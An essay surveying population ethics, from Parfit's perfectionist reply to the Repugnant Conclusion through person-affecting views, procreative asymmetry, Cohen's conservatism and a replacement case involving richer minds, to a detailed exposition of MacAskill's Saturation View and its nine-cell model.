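Derek Parfit hoped that perfectionism would help him avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 1986 essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, he began by imagining a choice for his own future between a century of ecstasy and an endless life with nothing good in it except potatoes and Muzak, the bland background music played in shops. Every day of the endless life would be slightly worth living, so its total value would eventually exceed that of the century. Parfit still thought the century would be better.

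Parfit considered a series of ever larger populations, each with a slightly lower quality of life than the one before. People first lose Mozart's music but keep that of lesser composers. By the last world, they have only Muzak and potatoes. Parfit proposed that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. By the best things he meant the finest art and creative work, the deepest relationships and whatever else does most to make life worth living.

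The phrase "other things equal" in the Repugnant Conclusion defeats an appeal to libraries more easily than it defeats this proposal, because Parfit places the best things inside people's lives, as part of what makes those lives go well. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* quotes a later article by Parfit in which people in the worst of these worlds have no art, science, deep love or friendship, and their lives resemble those of one- or two-year-old children who never develop. If their lives included the best things, they would no longer be drab lives of this kind.

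A series of small steps creates a problem for the proposal. The Uehiro Centre's *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy* describes a series in which each population is 100 times as large as the one before and has 99.9 per cent of its quality of life. Each step looks like an improvement. But after about 4,600 steps, quality has fallen from 100 to 1, and if "better than" is transitive, the final population is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, Parfit has to say that at least one step is not an improvement. The loss of Mozart's music doesn't clearly mark that step, because it can be gradual, with orchestras getting slightly worse and concerts slightly rarer until only one scratched recording is left. It is hard to believe that losing the recording matters more than any number of good lives if losing the last orchestra did not.

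### Imprecise comparisons

In a 2016 article, Parfit argued that none of the steps has to be a change for the worse. He thought that some things are only imprecisely comparable, such as the genius of Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, but it would make no sense to call them precisely equal, even if we knew every fact about them. Such comparisons are not transitive. Being a writer might be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, but being the more successful writer is better than being the less successful one.

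If each population in the series is only imprecisely equal to the next, nothing follows about how the first compares with the last, and the first can be much better. Accepting this reply means denying that a huge gain in numbers can ever outweigh a tiny loss of quality. The Uehiro Centre discusses a related reply, on which it is not fully determinate that each step is an improvement. If each of 4,600 claims is only 99 per cent true, and degrees of truth combine as probabilities do, the conclusion is hardly true at all. But people who judge one of the steps to be an improvement usually do not feel that their judgement is even slightly indeterminate.

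Parfit first suggested that worlds are imprecisely comparable because they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius persuaded him that the imprecision more likely came from a conflict between values, such as the quality of the best lives and total welfare. Such a conflict can also arise between worlds with the same number of people, which one step of the Mere Addition Paradox compares. In Parfit's example, one world has some people at level 101 and others at 95, and a second has everyone at 99. The second world has more welfare and more equality, but Parfit said that it might be only imprecisely as good, because the best things in life would be slightly worse. He admitted that this was not plausible in itself, but accepted it because he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

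Arrhenius denies that the example contains a conflict of values. The best things in life get slightly worse for the people who fall from 101 to 99, but they can improve more for the people who rise from 95. Alternatively, everybody's best things may stay the same, with only the pains shared more evenly. A perfectionist has little reason to object to either change.

The example also illustrates how perfectionism can neglect the worst off. Arrhenius proposes *Non-Elitism*, roughly the condition that a slight loss for one of the best-off people can be outweighed if enough of the worst-off people each gain at least as much and all of them end up at the same level. Even if the comparison is imprecise when only one person gains, he thinks the imprecision should disappear once enough people do. Parfit's original proposal is more vulnerable to this objection. Taken literally, it implies that lifting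 a billion people out of poverty would be a change for the worse if it meant closing the last opera house where anyone could hear Mozart. A perfectionist could treat the loss as one bad effect among others, but then a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and the Repugnant Conclusion might again follow.

### Good lives with too much suffering

A life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. Someone might have sixty wonderful years, full of music and friendship, followed by twenty years of suffering that almost outweighs them. Parfit called a world of such people *Roller-Coaster Z*, and the world of Muzak and potatoes *Drab Z*. Roller-Coaster Z still has all the best things in life, so perfectionism gives no reason to rank it below a smaller and happier population. Parfit recognised that Roller-Coaster Z raised further questions but set them aside.

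He might have accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z and rejected it for Drab Z. Arrhenius argues against this compromise by imagining a Drab Z with the same number of people as Roller-Coaster Z, all of them slightly better off. This Drab Z must be the better world, since everyone has more welfare and welfare is equally distributed within each world. So if Roller-Coaster Z is better than the small happy population, this Drab Z is too. A perfectionist could reply that other things are not equal, because only Roller-Coaster Z has Mozart. But she would then have to say that a world might be no better even though everybody in it was better off.

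Simon Beard, in *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), also concludes from such lives that perfectionism alone can neither avoid the Repugnant Conclusion nor fully explain why people find it repugnant. He proposes adding an asymmetry in which bad things such as suffering count differently from many good things, so good things cannot always make up for them. Roller-Coaster Z would then be bad because of its suffering, and Drab Z would be worse than the happy population because it lacks the best things.

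Parfit had argued that an asymmetry of this kind leads to what he called the *Ridiculous Conclusion*. If suffering adds up without limit but the value of good things does not, a large enough population of excellent lives, each with a little suffering, would be worse than a small population of equally good lives. Beard replies that perfectionism faces very similar objections, and that both sets of objections assume what they are meant to prove.

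## Why many hold that only welfare matters, and whose welfare

Welfarists can accept Parfit's best things in life as parts of welfare, but they refuse to follow Monod and Nagel in valuing knowledge apart from its benefit to anyone. Their main argument is short:

1. Nothing makes a world better or worse unless it is good or bad for someone.
2. Only beings that can fare well or badly have anything that is good or bad for them.
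3. Therefore only the welfare of such beings makes a world better or worse.

Ordinary cases support the first premise. A famine is bad because it is bad for the hungry, and a toothache that nobody has is not bad. The second premise excludes gravel and archives, since scattering a heap of gravel makes no difference to the gravel. Moore rejects the first premise in his early work. Floridi could accept the first and reject the second, because he thinks one can damage anything that exists.

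Arrhenius finds that people use the slogan "good for someone" for claims of different strength. The weakest is that two outcomes differ in value only if they differ in some human good. This means a world can't be better for its scenery alone, but rights and equal opportunities can still count, so the claim is weaker than welfarism. On a stronger claim, only goods that belong to separate individuals count. Suppose Ann and Ben both have welfare 10, and a change would raise Ann to 15 and Ben to 12. An egalitarian may find the new outcome worse in one respect because it is unequal, but this is incompatible with the stronger claim, since neither of them has lost anything. The strongest claim is that a better outcome must be better *for* at least one person than the alternative. Arrhenius suspects that much of its appeal comes from the weakest claim.

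### Moore's two worlds that nobody sees

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing is good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He admitted that an artist may work without thinking of the audience, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he held that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to the happiness or excellence of human lives. He added that nobody would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate.

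Moore quoted this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever could. One has the most beautiful mountains, seas, sunsets and stars they can think of, all in perfect proportion, and the other is one heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people who could affect nothing of greater value would have a duty to bring it about.

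A welfarist can reply that the example implicitly includes an observer, because we picture the filth when we imagine it, and Moore describes it as containing whatever is "most disgusting to us". Suppose two empty worlds differ only in their magnetic fields, which form a harmonious pattern in one and a jumble in the other, and no creature has ever been able to sense such fields. Few people feel that the first world is better. Moore could say that we are poor judges of beauty we cannot perceive, but then our confidence about the mountains may also come in good part from our ability to picture them.

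*The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) traces how Moore himself retreated from the view. In *Principia Ethica* he already gave unseen beauty little value. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. This rules out any value in Clockwork, but it is not welfarism, because the value of an experience might exceed what it adds to anyone's welfare.

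Even Moore's original judgement would barely support Clockwork, because his worlds differ in beauty, and a heap of filth, full of bacteria and half-decayed tissue, may be more intricate than a calm sea under the moon.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley published a case that became a standard test in environmental ethics. The last person to survive the collapse of the world system tries to kill every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if need be. Routley used the case against the principle that people may do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man meets both conditions, at least if a painless death doesn't harm an animal, yet he seems to act wrongly.

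Routley's paper, as Lamb points out, drew no conclusion about intrinsic value, but other philosophers did. As McShane explains in *Environmental Ethics*, early environmental ethicists argued that if nature matters only for serving human interests, destroying it once no humans remain is not wrong. They concluded that nature must have a value independent of us.

Welfarists have several replies. The animals have welfare, and even a painless death deprives them of whatever good life they had ahead. Feeling creatures might also otherwise evolve again from what the last man destroys. And an act can show a vicious character without making the world worse, so judging that he acts wrongly does not settle what the plants are worth.

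One can change the case to meet these replies. Suppose no animals are left, none could ever evolve again, and the man has good reasons for what he does. In Routley's own variant, which includes such reasons, a large last generation made sterile by radiation clears the remaining forests for quarries and plantations, perhaps because the work keeps people from brooding on their extinction. Someone to whom this still seems wrong need not reject the premise that everything good is good for someone. She may say that drought is bad for an oak, so clearing the forest harms the trees. Welfarists answer that drought is bad for an oak only in the way that rust is bad for an engine. On their view, a being can fare well or badly only if it can feel, or at least want something.

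Routley's colleague Stanley Benn applied the case to art. He thought that if all human beings and any other persons were going to perish next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would have an additional regret if some outstanding works perished with them. A welfarist might explain this regret by the artists' wish for their work to last, if fulfilling a wish can benefit someone after death. Don Mannison, another early critic, held that a world without valuers has no values. He also asked what one could say to people who don't share the intuition. That question is also awkward for welfarists to answer when someone does not find their first premise obvious.

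### The non-identity problem

Parfit's *non-identity problem* arises in worlds full of people. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies this to climate policy. Serious action today would change when people around the world meet and conceive, so different people would exist in the future, and the action would probably not make any particular one of them better off.

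Arrhenius gives the example of a country of a billion people choosing an energy policy. Dirty energy would give each of them welfare 51 instead of 50, but its waste would leave the next billion people at 5. With clean energy, a different billion people would live instead, at 90. The dirty policy is better for everyone alive today, and it is not worse for the people at 5, since their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have existed. Yet the clean policy obviously has the better outcome.

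If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone, this verdict is hard to explain. Parfit called the satisfactory theory of population he was looking for "Theory X". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports his conclusion that Theory X "will not take a person-affecting form".

But the welfarist argument needs only the claim that something is "good for" a person, which is weaker than the claim that it is "better for" them. A life at level 90 is good for the person who lives it, even if nonexistence would not have been worse for her. Parfit (2017) calls this an existential benefit in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, and bases a wide person-affecting principle on it. On such a principle, clean energy is the better choice because it would give the next billion people much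 greater benefits than dirty energy would give the different billion who would exist instead. *Population Ethics* likewise holds that a life of unrelenting suffering is bad for the person who lives it, even if we can't compare it with nonexistence.

Counting a good life as a benefit to whoever gets it saves welfarism, but it removes a reason for favouring people who already exist. Adding up these benefits leads back to the total view. Arrhenius shows that the total view still implies the Repugnant Conclusion when it is put in person-affecting language.

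### Making happy people

Many welfarists resist that result. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He thought morality concerns how we treat whatever people there are. On this view, the fact that a couple's child would be very happy gives them no moral reason to have the child.

Being neutral about adding people is hard to define precisely. It can't mean that adding a person leaves the world equally good, for a reason Greaves credits to the philosopher John Broome. A couple could have a child at welfare level 5, or the same child at level 100. If each option were exactly as good as having no child, the two would be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

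Narveson suggested that whether to have more people is a matter of taste, as is the choice between a rugged world with a few hardy people and a busier one with many varied cities. One can develop this into the view that worlds with different populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. But suppose the birth of one extra person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into torment. On this view, the world with the extra person would not be worse, because the two populations differ. Greaves reasonably concludes that the view makes too many worlds incomparable.

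### Present, necessary and actual people

Other views count only the welfare of a particular group of people when comparing outcomes. *Presentism* counts only people alive now. It has few serious defenders, because it implies that if two policies differ only in whether people in the next century have blissful or hellish lives, neither outcome is better.

A weaker form of presentism gives future people some weight. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed counting the living standards of existing people twice. This avoids the absurd result about the next century, but the view still needs a way to rank populations of future people, and Arrhenius objects that this brings back all the familiar problems. Dasgupta adds up welfare, for example, so his view implies the Repugnant Conclusion even when the very happy people are already alive and count double.

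*Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whichever option one takes. Peter Singer has discussed the idea with sympathy, and David Heyd has defended it outright. Suppose Xavier exists in any case and has three options:

- Option A gives Xavier welfare 51 and creates Yara at level 5.
- Option B gives Xavier welfare 50 and creates Yara at level 90.
- Option C leaves Xavier at 50, and Yara never exists.

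Since Yara does not exist in C, a necessitarian ignores her and ranks A above B because Xavier has one more unit of welfare in A. If C becomes impossible, Yara will exist either way, and B is better by 140 to 56. It is strange that the option of not having Yara could make it better to give her a poor life.

A more promising way to favour people who exist anyway is to minimise *comparative harm*. Each person in an outcome suffers a harm equal to the gap between her welfare there and the most she could have had under any option. People who don't exist in an outcome suffer no harm in it. In A, Yara suffers a harm of 85, while in B and C the only harm is Xavier's loss of one unit. A is therefore the worst option, and B and C are equally good, as Narveson's neutrality requires.

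In its simple form, this theory still gets the energy policy wrong. The people at level 5 would not exist under any other option, so they suffer no comparative harm, and the theory favours the dirty policy because it spares each present person a loss of one unit. Christopher Meacham answered in 2012 by pairing people across outcomes as counterparts. If each person at level 5 has a counterpart at level 90, each suffers a comparative harm of 85, and the theory favours the clean policy. Greaves accepts that this solves the problem. Oddly, though, if a child will have welfare 90 but could have had 100, the theory still counts her comparative harm of 10 as a reason not to have her at all, despite her excellent life. Like necessitarianism, it also lets an additional option change how the others compare. Meacham thinks this may be a strength, because it reflects what people could have had.

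*Actualism* counts everyone who ever has lived or will live, but not people who merely might have. Whether it counts a choice as right can depend on whether one makes that choice. In a variant of the energy case, the dirty policy again gives a billion present people one more unit each, but it also creates a billion people at level −30. With clean energy, no future people exist. If the country chooses dirty energy, the miserable people are actual, and the choice was wrong by 29 billion units. If it chooses clean energy, they never exist, so only the present people count, and the country should have chosen dirty energy. An actualist may ask why anyone should care about a ranking that involves people who will never exist. Arrhenius answers that we would then have just as little reason to rank an outcome that will never happen, even if everyone in it is actual.

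### The asymmetry between misery and happiness

Almost nobody is neutral about creating people who will be miserable. Even Narveson, who was neutral about creating happy people, thought there is a reason not to have a child whose life is bound not to be worth living. The *procreative asymmetry* is the combined view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better.

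On the simplest version of the asymmetry, happy lives add nothing, so creating a billion people at welfare level 5 is as good as creating a billion at level 90. This version also wrongly implies that an empty world would be better than one where a billion people have excellent lives and one person has a rare disease that makes life not worth living, because only the bad life counts.

*Population Ethics* describes a subtler version on which adding a happy life makes the new world incomparable with the old one. Happier populations can still be better than less happy ones of the same size, and the empty world is no longer better than the one with the disease. But the empty world is still not worse, and would not be worse even if nobody had the disease. According to *Population Ethics*, it is hard to take seriously any view on which a world of flourishing lives is no better than barren rock.

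A moderate version gives happy lives some value and misery extra weight. If misery counted ten times as much, a billion excellent lives would make up for one terrible one. Parents would still have a stronger reason not to have a miserable child than to have a happy one. Arrhenius thinks this captures the intuition behind the asymmetry. He also suspects that the strict version attracts people because, when they imagine adding happy children, they also imagine those children taking resources from people already here.

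### Replacing eight billion people

Most of these differences are small in everyday choices, but they become very large when a new population would replace the existing one. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today could live out their lives, with 50 units of welfare still to come for each. Alternatively, they could all die painlessly tonight, and 80 billion richer minds would come to exist, each with a life at level 60 and twice the complexity of a human being. In either case, nobody else will ever live. People who hope that AI systems will succeed humanity may face a version of this choice.

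On the total view, keeping the existing people is worth 8 billion × 50 = 400 billion units, and replacing them is worth 80 billion × 60 = 4,800 billion. It doesn't matter on this view who receives the welfare. *Population Ethics* notes that the view ranks creating someone at level 100 above raising an existing person from 1 to 100, because the first adds 100 units and the second adds 99. An additive complexity view also favors replacement, since the total complexity of minds rises from 8 billion human equivalents to 160 billion.

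| View | Keeping the 8 billion | Replacing them | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 400 billion | 4,800 billion | Replacing |
| Dasgupta's double weight for existing people | 800 billion | 4,800 billion | Replacing |
| Presentism or necessitarianism | 400 billion | 0 | Keeping |
| Actualism, if the replacement happens | 400 billion | 4,800 billion | Replacing |
| Actualism, if it does not happen | 400 billion | 0 | Keeping |
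| Additive complexity of all minds | 8 billion | 160 billion | Replacing |
| Additive complexity of existing minds only | 8 billion | 0 | Keeping |

Existing people would need more than 12 times the weight of newcomers for keeping them to be better, so doubling their weight would not be enough. A comparative view of harm also favours keeping them, because each would lose 50 units if replaced, while the new minds would not be harmed by never existing. Narveson wrote in 1978 that new people ought not to come at the expense of those who otherwise exist, even if total welfare would rise. Actualism gives no stable answer, because the replacement would count as an improvement only if somebody carried it out.

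The total view does not by itself permit the killing. A person can think that the replacement would make the world better but that killing everyone to achieve it would be wrong. Presentists disagree with the total view even when nobody kills anyone. If an asteroid will painlessly end all human life unless somebody deflects it, and the 80 billion minds will arise only if it strikes, the total view implies that the strike would be better, and presentists deny this.

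The case therefore divides people who count possible beings from people who count only existing ones, and both groups can include people who value welfare and people who value complexity. It would separate welfare from complexity if the 80 billion newcomers were just as complex but felt nothing. The total view would then favour keeping the existing people, by 400 billion to zero, while the additive complexity view would still favour replacing them, by the same margin as before.

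### Cohen's case for keeping what already has value

Someone who values complexity or art can also object to replacement without holding that only things that exist now count. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things of every kind, even when something more valuable could replace them.

If a city could melt down a fine old bronze statue and use the metal for two slightly finer ones, someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the city should melt it. Cohen thinks that a person can also value the statue as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for the value it contains. To someone who values it this way, a better statue is no substitute. People may also value it because they have a special relation to it, for example if they grew up meeting their friends beneath it. Cohen also suggests that people should accept some things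 as given instead of treating everything as open to change.

In a passage that *Question of conservatism* (2008) quotes, Cohen admits that conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". He can thus agree with the total view that the 80 billion minds would contain more value and still refuse to exchange the existing people for them. A presentist would also refuse, but because she thinks the outcome would be worse. Cohen's reason applies equally to cathedrals, languages and rainforests, which presentism about people does not cover. An imperative to preserve complexity would not give the same protection if it only required people to keep total complexity high, because the replacement would raise it.

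The limits of this protection are unclear. The review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that Cohen's bias is not absolute, and Cohen says that conservatives refuse replacement only within limits. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight this truth should carry against others. The new statues are only slightly finer than the old bronze, but the new minds contain 12 times as much welfare as the existing people have ahead of them. Someone could accept everything in Cohen's paper and still think that a gain this large exceeds the limits.

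Critics also doubt that the bias reflects anything beyond our own attachments. *Question of conservatism* observes that we would not wish for even better relationships with completely different people, and takes this to show that love distorts our preferences, in a fortunate but not strictly rational way. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, is more sympathetic. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of little value, and severing an attachment is painful, which is a reason to keep the object. A welfarist can accept this explanation, but it gives no reason to object to the replacement case, in which everyone dies painlessly and nobody is left to feel the loss.

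Alternatively, old things may have a kind of value that their replacements lack. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old bronze may then be worth more than the new statues. But this makes conservation one more quantity to add up, so enough new minds could outweigh the value of humanity's history.

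Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes accounts of conservatism based on the existence of valuable things, on the attitudes people should have towards them, and on what happens to the things themselves. He prefers the last, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. It treats valuable objects much as person-affecting views treat people. Melting a bronze statue is bad for the statue, whereas a statue that nobody ever casts loses nothing. This view would protect art and complex structures from replacement even when nobody is attached to them. But it requires that things can be good or bad for a statue, which contradicts the second premise of the argument for welfarism.

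## Variety among lives as a source of value

Someone can doubt that anything is bad for a statue and still feel that a universe full of copies of one happy person would lack something. This suggests a position between welfarism and theories that value structure for its own sake. On this position, value still requires lives or experiences that go well, but the amount they add depends on how much they differ from one another.

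William MacAskill develops a theory of this kind in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft from Forethought that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. He offers it as a candidate for the Theory X that Parfit sought, but does not claim that readers should accept it outright.

### The monoculture problem

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, though some are slightly better off than others, and people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, talents and accomplishments. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in *Variety* and has the same life history. He thinks *Variety* is better, but most axiologies rank *Homogeneity* higher because it has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality.

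Two principles that almost all prominent theories accept are enough to prove that ranking:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in one as in the other and someone is better off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good.

Suppose welfare in Variety ranges from 90 to 100. Variety* has the same people, with lives just as different from one another, but everyone is at 100. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety. Homogeneity also has everyone at 100, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as Variety* and therefore better than Variety.

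Someone who prefers Variety can reject Anonymity, since Variety* also seems better than Homogeneity. But she also has to limit Pareto. If the same people could live either varied lives or identical lives that were very slightly better for each of them, she would sometimes choose the varied ones.

Human societies have never faced this choice in a pure form, because attempts to enforce uniformity have usually made people worse off. If digital minds are possible, that could change, because a civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources and copy it exactly. Any theory that ranks outcomes only by welfare levels implies that it should do so. MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*. If several kinds of life tied for the most efficient, such a theory would permit a mixture of them but would not rank it above copies of a single kind.

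### Arguments for valuing variety

People might prefer Variety even if variety has no value in itself. Diverse societies learn more and adapt better, so people may be mistaking variety's usefulness for intrinsic value. A varied future may also appeal because nobody is certain what is good, and such a future is more likely to contain some of whatever turns out to matter. MacAskill accepts that both considerations have force but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for them.

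MacAskill asks readers to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far. With the same resources, a civilisation could produce a different moment that is very slightly better, so it produces that one over and over, and the first never occurs. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. But a sceptic can explain this feeling in the same way as the original one. If people acquired a liking for novelty because novelty was useful, that liking would not vanish when they imagine a case in which novelty has no use.

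His second argument starts from choices within a single life. Few people who could live for an extremely long time would spend it reliving their best moment, even if they could never become bored. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too. C. I. Lewis, R. M. Hare and MacAskill himself have all suggested the principle of *living every life once*, which judges outcomes by asking which one we would choose if we had to live every life in it, one after another.

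The principle matches the total view only if a long life is exactly as good as the sum of its parts, and most people do not value their lives that way. After reading one great novel, they would rather read another than reread the first, so the principle implies that a world is better if Alice and Bob read different books. But many people also want to stay married to the same person or keep the same religion, and in those matters the principle implies that sameness between people is better. Whether it supports the Repugnant Conclusion depends on whether people would give up a short, sublime life for a very long, mediocre one.

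Loss of memory complicates the comparison. Someone who has forgotten eating an ice cream loses little by having the same flavour again, and might well choose it over a slightly worse flavour. But a composer who forgets a song she wrote and writes it again seems to have wasted her effort. This suggests that variety matters more for creation and discovery than for pleasure. The ice cream case also weakens the inference from the value of variety within one life to its value among many lives, because copies who know nothing of one another are more like the forgetful eater than like someone who remembers living the same day a thousand times.

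MacAskill also appeals to cases where value seems to come from a kind of thing existing at all. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. One could say the same about experiences. A welfarist could even explain the value of the original *David* by the new type of experience it made possible. Finally, MacAskill argues that accepting the value of variety helps solve other problems in population ethics, though how much this supports the view depends on how well the resulting theory works.

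The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026) that the same objection would rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from welfare. This is correct, but it will not trouble welfarists, who already deny that such value exists. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life makes some of her moments less good than they could have been, but this gives no grounds for complaint on behalf of those moments, because her life as a whole is better. He suggests that the same may be true of humanity if the boundaries between people are not morally deep. However, nobody enjoys the whole of Variety in the way that this person enjoys the whole of her life.

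A commenter on Forethought's newsletter questions the example itself, pointing out that the copies would remember friends who do not exist, because everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of the same person. If real relationships are part of welfare, the copies are much worse off than the original. The problem remains, however, because a civilisation could copy whole communities instead of individuals. A reader of MacAskill's replies accepts this, but finds many copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than many copies of one person. The preference for variety may therefore be weaker when what is copied is itself rich and varied.

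### How the Saturation View works

The theory assigns every possible experience to a *type*, based on features such as whether it is visual or emotional, its complexity and its subject. A distance between types measures how different they are, and a measure, μ, gives the size of each region of types. MacAskill calls the whole space of types the landscape and compares it to a colour wheel in the dark, with lights above the colours. Each good experience feeds current into the light above its own colour and the lights nearby. Additional current brightens a spot by less and less, and no spot can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world depends on how brightly it lights the wheel.

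More formally, a world contains bearers of value, each with a type *t* and a welfare level *u*. These could be experiences, whole lives, or events such as the satisfaction of a preference. Welfare is not part of the type, so two experiences can be of one type although one is better than the other. The *intensity* at a point *s* of the landscape is the total positive welfare nearby:

*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*u*) κ(*d*(*t*, *s*) / *R*(|*u*|)),

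where the sum runs over all bearers with positive welfare. In the simplest version *f*(*u*) is just *u*. The distance between *t* and *s* is *d*(*t*, *s*), and *R* is the bearer's reach, which may increase with its welfare. The function κ equals 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of the reach. Negative welfare produces a separate intensity, *I*⁻(*s*), in the same way.

A *saturation function* φ turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises by ever smaller amounts and approaches 1 without reaching it. The last ingredient is the *cap density* *C*(*s*), which sets how much value is available at each point when it is fully lit. Its total over the landscape must be finite. The value of a world *w* is then

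*V*(*w*) = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*).

Many theories fit this formula. The Saturation View further requires that no single type can light the whole landscape, however many copies there are. It also requires *low-welfare confinement*, which means that no number or arrangement of experiences barely better than nothing can produce as much value as better experiences can. In MacAskill's preferred version, each experience lights only a tiny part of the landscape, and φ is almost a straight line until the number of similar experiences becomes very large.

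He openly says that he chose much of this structure for its results. He advises readers not to read too much into types, distance and measure, and to treat them by default as mathematical devices that produce the desired ranking. The value of variety alone supports only a φ that rises ever more slowly. The ceiling on brightness, the finite total for the caps and low-welfare confinement are additional assumptions that allow the theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the other problems of the total view.

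### A model with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. The eight outer cells hold experiences with a welfare of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01, and the centre holds those closer to zero. An experience of an outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A corner type therefore lights four cells, and an edge type (one in the middle of a side) lights six. Experiences at the centre light only the centre. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), every cell has a cap of 1, and the value of a world is its total positive brightness minus its total negative brightness.

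Suppose a world has 60 units of welfare, all of one edge type. Each of six cells receives 10 units and has a brightness of 10/11, so the world's value is 5.45. If the 60 units are instead spread evenly over the eight outer types, each type has 7.5. Each corner cell receives 4.375 units, each edge cell 7.5 and the centre cell 12.5. Their brightnesses are 0.81, 0.88 and 0.93, and the world's value is 7.71.

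| Positive welfare | Types | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | One edge type | 5.45 |
| 60 | All eight outer types equally | 7.71 |
| 24 | All eight outer types equally | 6.38 |
| Any amount | One edge type | Below 6 |
| Any amount | Barely good experiences at the centre | Below 1 |
| Any amount | All types | Below 9 |

A varied world with 24 units of welfare is thus better than any monoculture, however large. The theory could also be demanding about the future, since in the model a joyful world can still fall far short of the best possible one if all its lives come from one part of the landscape. MacAskill gives the example of a future with very diverse lives descended from ours, but none that are alien or otherwise inhuman. He adds that people who each pursue the best life for themselves might all choose the same one, so they may have to coordinate to produce variety, as they do to produce clean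 air.

### How the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism

In the nine-cell model, no number of barely good experiences is worth more than 1, so the varied world with a value of 6.38 is better than any population with only such experiences. Adding barely good lives to a happy world improves it slightly, but the argument behind the Mere Addition Paradox fails at the step that levels everyone down to such lives. Levelling would remove all the outer types, and the gain in total welfare and equality cannot make up for the lost variety. MacAskill therefore accepts the principle behind that step only when the types of everyone's lives stay the same.

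The model goes much further than this requires. A single edge-type experience with a welfare of 1.2 has a value of 1, which is more than any number of experiences at 0.009 have together. The full theory need not imply anything so extreme, because it allows other caps and reaches.

Low-welfare confinement is the crucial assumption. One defence is that only some variety is worth having, and that the repugnance of a vast drab world shows that its variety is not. This makes the theory consistent with rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, but gives no independent reason to reject it. MacAskill also argues that the range of barely positive welfare levels is tiny compared with the range above it, so it probably contains little variety. But this fits badly with his rule that welfare is not part of a type. If every type of experience could occur in a faint version, barely good experiences could be as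 varied as excellent ones. His better argument is that some types have no faint version. He doubts that an experience of creative insight or of the sublime can be barely pleasant, as a bicycle ride can.

That argument works for experiences but not for whole lives. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that enough lives like those in Parfit's Roller-Coaster Z could light the whole landscape. MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences, and he accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion because he does not find it repugnant.

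The ceiling on value also rules out *fanaticism*, the view that any guaranteed good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. In the nine-cell model, every outcome is worth less than 9. A gamble that yields a wonderful outcome with probability *p*, and an empty world otherwise, therefore has an expected value below 9*p*. If *p* is below 0.7, the gamble is worse than a guarantee of the world worth 6.38.

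One argument for fanaticism repeatedly multiplies the welfare in the good outcome by ten and its probability by 0.999. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 steps the chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion trillion. On the Saturation View, the steps stop being improvements once the good outcome contains so much that ten times as much welfare could only add more of what is already abundant.

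Another reader of the newsletter asks why brightness should have a ceiling, when a logarithm also rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With a logarithm, Variety would still be better than Homogeneity when their total welfare is similar, but the Repugnant Conclusion would return. If φ(*x*) were log₂(1 + *x*) in the nine-cell model, the varied world with 24 units would have a value of about 16.4, which about ten million experiences at level 0.009 would exceed. MacAskill answers that there is only so much evaluative terrain to light. That explains why the number of types might be limited, but not why copies of one type should have a limited total value.

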